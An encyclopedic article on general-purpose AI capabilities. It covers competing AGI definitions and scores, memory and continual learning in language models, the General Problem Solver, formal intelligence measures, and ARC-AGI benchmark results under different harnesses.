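# General-purpose capabilities of advanced AI: problem solving, generalisation, analogy, continual learning and memory

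## Which abilities are meant, and how current AI systems learn and store

General-purpose capabilities let one artificial intelligence (AI) system do many kinds of work, including work nobody specifically prepared it for. A chess engine can beat every human player but lacks these capabilities because it can only play chess. Large language models, which are programs built from very large collections of text and often images and sound, have them to some degree. They can answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers, companies and governments have published competing definitions, tests and scores for the extent of these capabilities and for whether the systems keep learning once in use.

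Much of this work concerns "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the range of human ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, one of their co-authors, who coined it independently in 2001. The book that took Legg's term as its title described AGI systems that would have skills and also "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. Later definitions break this requirement into several abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, learning continually, using memory flexibly, reasoning by analogy and fitting decisions to circumstances.

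### The abilities in everyday terms

A nurse who moves to a new hospital needs every one of these abilities.

In psychology, problem solving means getting from a present situation to a desired one when no known routine works. For example, a nurse may have to work out why an infusion pump is showing an unfamiliar alarm. Reasoning is the part of problem solving that involves drawing conclusions from facts. If the alarm sounds only when the patient bends an arm, for instance, the tube is probably kinking at the elbow. Psychologists call this fluid reasoning when the material is unfamiliar and stored knowledge gives little help, and several formal measures of intelligence are meant to quantify much the same ability.

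Generalisation means performing well on cases one has not learned from, as the nurse does with every new patient. It gets harder under distribution shift, when the cases met later differ in kind from those learned from, as when a nurse moves to a children's ward after ten years with adults. Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that learning one task has on learning or performing another. Knowing one hospital's records program makes the next one quicker to learn, but it can also cause mistakes if the key that saved an entry in the old program deletes it in the new one.

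Analogical reasoning carries a conclusion from a familiar situation to a less familiar one. The nurse might explain a narrowed artery by comparing it to a half-closed tap. In both, an obstruction reduces the flow and pressure builds up behind it, even though an artery looks nothing like a tap. Matching two situations by such relations, rather than by how their parts look, is called structure mapping.

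Continual learning, a term from machine learning, means acquiring new knowledge and skills over a sequence of experiences while keeping and building on the old ones. People do this routinely; a nurse who learns a new hospital's forms doesn't forget how to draw blood. Neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, can sharply lose earlier abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This problem reflects a tension between stability (keeping what was learned) and plasticity (remaining able to learn), since improving one often reduces the other. Some old lessons should be dropped, however, because changes in the environment, known as concept drift, can make them false, as when a dosing guideline is revised.

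The other phrases in the cluster are less precise. "Flexible memory" has no agreed definition, but it usually covers storing what will matter, retrieving it when it is relevant, and correcting it when the facts change. For example, the nurse recalls that this patient reacted badly to a drug last month, and also that the doctor has since traced the reaction to something else. "Context-specific decision making" means answering the same question differently when circumstances differ, as when two patients report the same pain but the one with kidney disease needs a different drug. The nearest established term, cognitive flexibility, covers only part of this. Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to switch between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. "Learning from experience" leaves unclear where the lesson is stored and how long it lasts.

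One measure of how much a system benefits from its experience is the gain, which is the system's score when it keeps that experience minus its score when it starts fresh each time. If an AI assistant completes 70 tasks in 100 with its notes from earlier work and 62 without them, the gain is 8. Economists use the term general-purpose technology for a technology that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions by its users. Electricity is the standard example.

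### Where a language model holds what it has learned

A system built on a language model can store what it learns in the model's weights, in its context, or in files kept by the surrounding software.

The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training sets, and a large model has many billions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, which predicts each fragment from the ones before it. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the real fragment and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of these steps, the weights hold grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, though not as entries that anyone could look up. Post-training then adjusts the weights, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The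 developer normally fixes the weights at release, so millions of people use the same weights and their conversations don't change them.

The context is the text and other input a model can read while producing its current output, and the context window is the maximum size of the context. Each new fragment of output depends on the model's weights and everything in the context, so changing the context can change what the model does. For example, if a user pastes in three reports in a firm's house style and asks for a fourth, the model will probably follow that style. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task by using examples or feedback in the context, without any change to the weights. The improvement lasts only as long as those examples or feedback stay in the context.

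An agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and notes, and lets it act in a loop. The harness can save a note at the end of one session and put it back into the model's context at the start of another.

Suppose that on Monday a user tells an assistant to put the date at the top of every report. The correction stays in the context for the rest of that session, and the assistant follows it. A new session on Tuesday starts without the correction unless the harness saved a note and loads it. The correction reaches the weights only if the developer later includes the exchange in further training, which normally means a new version of the model for everyone. A saved note works only through the context, so if the harness fails to find it, or buries it among a thousand others, the assistant behaves as though it had never been corrected. Burnell and colleagues observe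 that many current systems learn only in training or in the context, and hold that a robust system should also acquire and retain knowledge over time.

### Three lists of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks is at the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly and infers a smaller number of underlying abilities. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below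 it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts more than 80 narrow abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of the broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%.

The Google DeepMind list also has ten entries, called faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others. The list describes what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting where each system falls in the human range on each faculty.

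*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, published by the OECD in June 2025, describes nine scales of AI capability, from language to robotics. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 represents full human equivalence. A system reaches a level only if it shows most of what the level describes "consistently and reliably".

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
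| Learning | No separate entry; part of memory storage, the capability "to continually learn new information" | To "acquire new knowledge, skills, or understanding through experience, study, or instruction" | The "acquisition" of knowledge, meaning "structured information" |
| Memory | To "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences"; retrieval counts separately | To "store and retrieve information over time" | What "ensures storage and retrieval" of knowledge |
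| Reasoning | "Deliberate but flexible control of attention to solve novel 'on the spot' problems" | To "draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles" | No separate scale; part of problem solving |
| Problem solving | No separate entry; falls mostly under on-the-spot reasoning | To "find effective solutions to domain-specific problems" | "Integrating qualitative, quantitative and logical information through multi-step reasoning" |

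The lists overlap a good deal but divide the abilities differently, and the division between learning and memory matters most here. Burnell and colleagues call it a learning failure when a system recalls its old knowledge perfectly but cannot update it, and a memory failure when a system takes in a fact and later loses it. Under the Hendrycks definitions, both are failures of memory storage. So "the model has no long-term memory" and "the model does not learn after release" can describe the same defect.

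Only Burnell and colleagues list analogy separately, and they place it under reasoning. They also list forgetting, the removal of outdated or irrelevant information, as an ability that a good memory needs.

### The 2025 scores, and the zero for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models made by OpenAI: GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Each ability contributes up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
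|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score doubled in two years while memory storage stayed at zero, and the test conditions largely explain why. In one test, the system is taught an arbitrary, named cipher and, after 48 hours' worth of other experience, asked for a message in that cipher. The request must come in a new session, with external tools switched off. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from the first session once its context is emptied and its files are removed, so it can only score zero, whatever its other abilities. The rule gives internet search as an example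 of an external tool but leaves unclear whether a notes file that comes with the product also counts.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the strictness. They use the term "capability contortion" for relying on a strength to make up for a missing ability, as when users paste an entire codebase into a long context because the model cannot retain it. They argue that such workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

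Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and would test the whole system, built-in tools included. Companies often do not disclose how their products work, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the bare model is a poor guide to the product people use. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer on picking up a calculator. A memory test with web access may likewise measure only the ability to search. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that, for any test borrowed from humans, decades of validation on people cannot establish that an item measures the same property in a machine, or that memory and tool conditions are comparable. When assessing lasting learning, it seems best to ask for two scores: one with the files switched off, to measure what the weights retain, and one with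 them on, to measure what a user gets.

### How the adding-up changes the verdict

A total of 57% also depends on how one combines the ten scores. If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 90, because its strengths make up for the missing ability. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system at 90% with nothing on memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

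Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the choice of average into a dial. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean with exponent p is

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The generalised mean with exponent p equals the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and equals the harmonic mean at p = −1. Low scores have more influence on the result as p decreases. Fourati computes the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (an earlier version of the published total) to 24%.

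Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down at zero, which is why GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16% despite its zero for memory. The choice of one millionth is a convention, but it affects the result. With scores written as proportions of 1, the system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets a geometric mean of 25% if the zero is replaced with one millionth and 13% if it is replaced with one billionth.

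The case for the stricter measure is that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the rest. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models, each compared with one outside benchmark. The measure also treats all ten abilities as indispensable, which is doubtful for some of them. A deaf person would score zero on auditory processing but would not therefore lack general intelligence. Memory storage is more plausibly indispensable, since so many other abilities build on it. In Fourati's simulation, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 adds three points to the ordinary average but lifts the geometric mean from 16% to roughly 55%.

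### What has changed since

The OECD's first ratings describe AI systems as of November 2024, some time before the ratings were published. They put AI at level 2 for problem solving and level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory. Older symbolic programs for jobs such as logistics planning earned the level 2 rating. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that language models reached only level 1 because they were brittle and prone to making things up. For learning, the experts judged systems mainly by their design. Level 3 systems generalise from stored knowledge but "lack real-time learning capabilities", while level 4 systems must learn step by step through interaction with the world. The OECD planned an update for early 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, uses the indicators to estimate how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations, so the age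 of the ratings matters beyond AI research.

The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are also out of date, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on them in November 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better inside an agentic harness, "especially for memory". Results from add-on memory systems are consistent with this. LongMemEval tests recall across chat sessions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it checks whether a system can store facts from conversation, combine facts from several sessions, track when each was true, replace those that change, and indicate when the answer is not there. Memory systems score between 68% and 85% on it, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). But every answer on the test is something a participant said, so the scores show recall of facts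 and not whether a system has picked up a skill or a way of working. There is less evidence on learning itself. When Google DeepMind released its list in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, named learning among the five faculties with the largest gaps in available tests.

Reasoning about unfamiliar problems has improved the most. GPT-5 scored zero on what Hendrycks and colleagues call adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes without warning. They linked that ability to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive worlds in which a system has to discover the goal and the rules. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. A harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request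 to the next raised its score to 99.9%.

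## General problem solving

The idea of a single program for every kind of problem goes back to the first years of AI research. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. In a speech from the same period, which Roitblat (2025) quotes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Simon predicted that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the range "to which the human mind has been applied". GPS fell well short of this, mainly because a person had to describe each problem in the right form before GPS could start on it.

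### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver (GPS) separates its search method from the facts about any one problem. A person supplies the possible situations (states), the actions that turn one state into another (operators), a start, a goal, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences between states. The program then applies means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and finds an operator in the table that would reduce it. If one of the operator's preconditions is not yet met, the program makes meeting it a new goal and runs the same procedure on that goal.

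A stock teaching example, which the programmer Hakan Kjellerstrand has coded in the language Picat, concerns a parent who has to get a son to school in a car with a dead battery. The search goes like this:

1. The son is at home and should be at school. Driving him there removes the difference but requires a working car.
2. The car does not work. The repair shop can install a battery if it knows about the problem and has its money.
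3. The shop does not know about the problem. The parent can explain it once the two are in contact.
4. They are not in contact. The parent can telephone, given the shop's number.
5. The parent lacks the number but owns a phone book, so looking it up requires nothing further.

The program then works back up the chain, dealing with the payment as it goes. The finished plan is to look up the number, phone the shop, explain the problem, pay, have the shop install the battery, and drive to school.

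The routine was general in that it could also tackle a sliding-tile puzzle or a proof in logic. But somebody had to write down the six actions, with what each requires and changes, and had already decided that the battery matters and the colour of the car doesn't. If a school bus stops outside the house, the program will never use it unless the list includes an operator for taking the bus. A University of Texas summary, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, describes the aim as solving problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area".

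How a problem is encoded can matter more than the search that follows. Roitblat gives the example of a checkerboard with two opposite corners removed, both of them red, and asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone who encodes this as a question about placing dominoes faces an enormous search, since even the full board has over 12 million arrangements. No search is needed if the problem is encoded in terms of colour. Every domino covers one red and one black square, and the board now has 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so the dominoes can't cover it.

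Roitblat argues that language models depend on people much as GPS did. People choose the problem, the training data, the network design and the measure of success, so the machine only adjusts numbers. On this view, models can repeat insights that people have published but cannot solve an insight problem with no known answer. That last claim has turned out to be wrong. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The claim that models depend on people to encode problems holds up better, because mathematicians had stated both problems exactly long before any model worked on them. A good test of general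 problem solving should therefore leave the encoding to the system.

### Two formal measures

GPS came with no measure of how general it was. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, under the name universal intelligence. It adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could run, and simple environments count for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

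- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has observed, done and received as reward so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
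- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, and it halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can compute this number exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The program lengths depend on the programming language too. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to each length, which hardly matters for long programs but can reorder the short ones, and the short ones get most of the weight in the score. The formula also doesn't account for where an ability came from, so an agent with the right moves built in scores as well as one that works them out.

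François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, made the origin of an ability central. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation summarises Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as treating general intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Leaving out some weightings, a system's score on one task is

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

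and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are what the system had built in that helps with the task, and experience is what it had to take in on the way to the skill. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training material does not already give away. Chollet expresses all three in terms of information about the solution.

The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. For example, suppose two hypothetical systems, Archive and Learner, play three games whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Archive comes with nearly complete solutions to all three, so it plays well from the first move. Learner starts with almost nothing and loses reward while it learns how each game works.

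| | Weight | Archive's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Game 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Game 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Archive scores higher than Learner on the Legg-Hutter measure. Suppose both programs end up fully skilled and that generalisation difficulty is 1 for both. If Archive has priors of 0.9 and experience of 0.1, its score on Chollet's measure is 1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1. If Learner has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, its score is 1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5.

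Archive could score zero in every other environment and still lead on the first measure. If the weights continue as 1/16, 1/32 and so on, the environments after the third game have a total weight of only 1/8, so a reward of 0.6 in all of them would raise Learner's score to just 0.73. Real programming languages spread the weight over far more environments than this example does, but they still give simple ones more weight. Chollet's measure is more informative for someone who wants to know how a system will cope with a task its makers never thought of. It is hard to apply in practice to large language models, because nobody can say how much of a solution was already in the model's weights.

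### Puzzles meant to resist preparation

To get around this, Chollet designed tasks for which preparation would be of little use. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, appeared alongside the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape can be symmetrical.

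For years language models scored very low on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, so it was already familiar with the format.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks whose rules interact or apply in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on one of its tasks, compared with 30 seconds on an older one. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%. By the end of the year, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Among contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose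 from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal.

It is less clear how unfamiliar these tasks still were. The hidden tasks resemble the public ones, and a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened, by accident or on purpose. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched green to 3 and magenta to 6 in its reasoning. ARC tasks use the same numbering, but the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours.

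Very narrow systems can also score respectably. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a network with only 7 million parameters (weights) that reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it costs $0.000035 per task. Neither system can do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. As Roitblat warns, a solver may pass a test by a method that works only on that test, and one cannot tell from the score alone whether it did.

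### What an ARC-AGI-3 game asks for

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, which are a few keys, an undo and sometimes a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the coloured shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. The system has to experiment to work out the mechanics, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

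The designers tried to rule out shortcuts. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Random play must not win any level more than once in 10,000 attempts. The hidden games differ in kind from the public ones, unlike in the earlier versions.

Scoring follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful human needed, divided by the number the AI used, and then squared. A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

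A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person would get. The human baseline for a level comes only from people who finished it. The Foundation reports that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### The same model under two setups

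At release, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two later models also stayed below 1%. The Foundation reviewed 160 runs by these two models and attributed the failures to three systematic reasoning errors, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI found another cause when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the hidden games, on which the model had scored only 7.8%. The test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

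OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old material, used compaction, which summarises a long record to fit in the context. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted the change as fair because OpenAI had not developed the settings for this benchmark and offers them to all users of its programming interface.

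ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
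| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | no score given |

Faisal gives Fable 5.2 a slightly higher figure, 81.2%. Either way it leads on the Standard harness.

The weights are identical in both columns, so the gap comes from how much of the model's thinking is kept from one move to the next, not from anything it learned in training. The costs support this explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at one setting for reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% for $40,705 on the Standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with the adapter. The Standard run cost more because the model had to rediscover things it had already worked out. The Standard score still shows how well a model can decide what is worth writing down, but it understates how well the model solves unfamiliar games. The March results probably did so too, though nobody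 has rerun those older models to measure by how much.

Harnesses that people build specifically for these games can raise scores greatly, but not on every game. The ARC Prize Foundation tested one that took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games with this method, with its weights unchanged. The people who chose the procedure deserve some of the credit for that score, much as the people who wrote GPS's operators deserved some of the credit for its solutions.

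GPT-6 Astra worked out more of the states and operators itself, whereas GPS needed a person to supply them. On the Standard harness, its notes recorded object positions, the state of each mechanism, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", in a shorthand it had made up for the game. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Systems that don't use the largest commercial models can also do this kind of problem solving. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that tests hypotheses in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

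Counting actions captures only the experience term in Chollet's formula. The priors of a model that has read much of the internet, and perhaps practised on thousands of games, are unknown but surely large. ARC Prize also points out that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model's symbolic descriptions of the games impressive but said that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

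### Whether "general" means anything

Some critics think that all these tests are meant to measure something that does not exist. One reason they give is the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. These establish that no method of search or prediction beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose three boxes each hold a red or a blue ball, and a program sees the first two balls and must predict the third. There are eight possible arrangements. Whatever the first two balls are, the third is red in one arrangement and blue in another, so every prediction rule is right in exactly four of the eight.

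The theorem rules out a method that is better at everything, but only if all arrangements count equally. Suppose the two arrangements with a single colour are twice as common as each of the others. Then the rule "same colour as the second box" is right 60% of the time, and the opposite rule 40%. The real world has regularities like this, and a system that exploits widespread ones can do well across many problems. Legg and Hutter's weights build in such an assumption by favouring simple environments. The theorem is therefore compatible with general ability, but it shows that any claim of generality needs to state the range of problems it covers.

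In a post reproduced in the blog essay *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, calls general intelligence "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real". Vallor compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and argues that scientists now break intelligence down into separate capabilities, which explain everything the older idea was supposed to explain. This overstates the agreement among psychologists, since the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory still includes general intelligence. But that theory is based on tests of people, and machines need not show the same pattern.

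The essay accepts much of Vallor's case but still defends the term "AGI" as a description of a product. The term "word processor" doesn't name a natural kind, but people know what a word processor does, and word processors changed office work without taking over all of a secretary's tasks. AGI could likewise mean a technology that can do enough intellectual tasks that employers stop hiring people to do them. This definition is coherent, but it makes generality depend partly on wages and prices.

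Others defend the scientific idea by treating generality as a matter of degree. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue, which could play only chess, with the methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered Go and whose variants mastered chess and Atari games. Humans are more general still, though they cannot match the best chess programs at chess. The supplement notes that no mature theory explains how to measure these degrees, and suggests looking at how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. For example, someone who has memorised the way to three shops may reach them faster than a neighbour who has studied the map, but only the neighbour can find a fourth shop.

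Results from GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor favour the view that some abilities carry over widely. In July 2026, Sol had solved a famous conjecture but scored 7.8% on a benchmark of games that members of the public could finish. This contrast at first seemed to support Vallor, because it is what one would expect if intelligence were a loose collection of unrelated skills. Much of the contrast disappeared when OpenAI let the model keep its own reasoning, and within two months a successor sold for general use had nearly completed the benchmark. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed how many similar games the successor was trained on.

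## Generalising from past experience

The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games were new to the models that played them, so any help must have come from earlier cases. Earlier cases help only when they have something in common with the new one. For example, a clerk who has priced a hundred parcels can price the next one because the courier firm uses the same formula for all of them.

### Memorising cases and learning rules

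A program's training error is its average error on the cases it learned from. Its generalisation error is its average error on new cases of the same kind. The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the training error. In symbols, for a program f that has learned from n cases:

- Training error: R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n cases.
- Generalisation error: R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the average over new cases drawn from D.
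- Generalisation gap: R(f) − R̂(f).

Here x describes a case, y is its right answer, and ℓ is the size of the program's mistake. D is the distribution, meaning which kinds of case occur and how often. Nobody can average over every possible case, so researchers estimate R(f) on a sample they kept out of training.

Suppose a courier charges £3 plus £2 per kilogram. Three programs must work out the prices from records of three parcels of books, which take up two litres per kilogram. The lookup program stores the records and gives the middle price, £7, for any other parcel. The weight program finds the courier's real formula. The volume program predicts a price of £3 plus £1 per litre.

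| Parcel | Weight | Volume | True price | Lookup | Weight rule | Volume rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, on record | 1 kg | 2 l | £5 | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Books, on record | 2 kg | 4 l | £7 | £7 | £7 | £7 |
| Books, on record | 4 kg | 8 l | £11 | £11 | £11 | £11 |
| Books, new | 3 kg | 6 l | £9 | £7 | £9 | £9 |
| Pillows, new | 1 kg | 20 l | £5 | £7 | £5 | £23 |

All three programs have a training error of zero. The lookup program fails on the new parcel of books because it has only memorised its training examples. The volume rule passes that test, and would pass it for any number of book parcels. It fails once the firm starts to carry pillows, because the distribution has shifted and volume no longer predicts weight. On the pillows it does worse than the program that learned nothing. A small generalisation gap on one distribution therefore does not guarantee a small gap on another.

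A program with too little room to store the answer to each case can only do well by using something the cases share. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a version of this for prompts, the written instructions that people give a language model. If a prompt is much shorter than the number of cases used to tune it, its success on them carries over to new cases from the same distribution. A longer prompt's success may not carry over, because the prompt has room to encode the individual answers.

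Large language models have the capacity to memorise a great deal, but they still generalise. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that larger models may memorise more of their data yet overfit less, meaning that they fit the quirks of the training cases less closely. Storage capacity alone evidently doesn't determine how well a network generalises.

### How a model learns from a prompt

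Ordinary text contains many small tasks. Glossaries, price lists and tables of verb endings each follow a pattern, and a model predicts the rest of a page better if it works out the pattern from the beginning of that page. Memorising the pattern is of limited use because the next page follows a different one. Over a vast number of pages, training therefore favours weights that pick up patterns quickly. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and many use it to explain in-context learning.

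For example, suppose a user invents an operation called "dax", which doubles the first number and adds the second. The user types three worked examples without explaining the rule, then asks for 3 dax 5. Suppose also that the model's training leaves only three possible rules, and that "add both numbers, then add 2" starts with twice the weight of each of the others.

| Prompt so far | Double the first, add the second | Double the second, add the first | Add both, then add 2 | Likeliest answer to 3 dax 5 |
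|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 dax 2 = 6 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 dax 5 = 9 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 10 |
| 4 dax 1 = 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11 |

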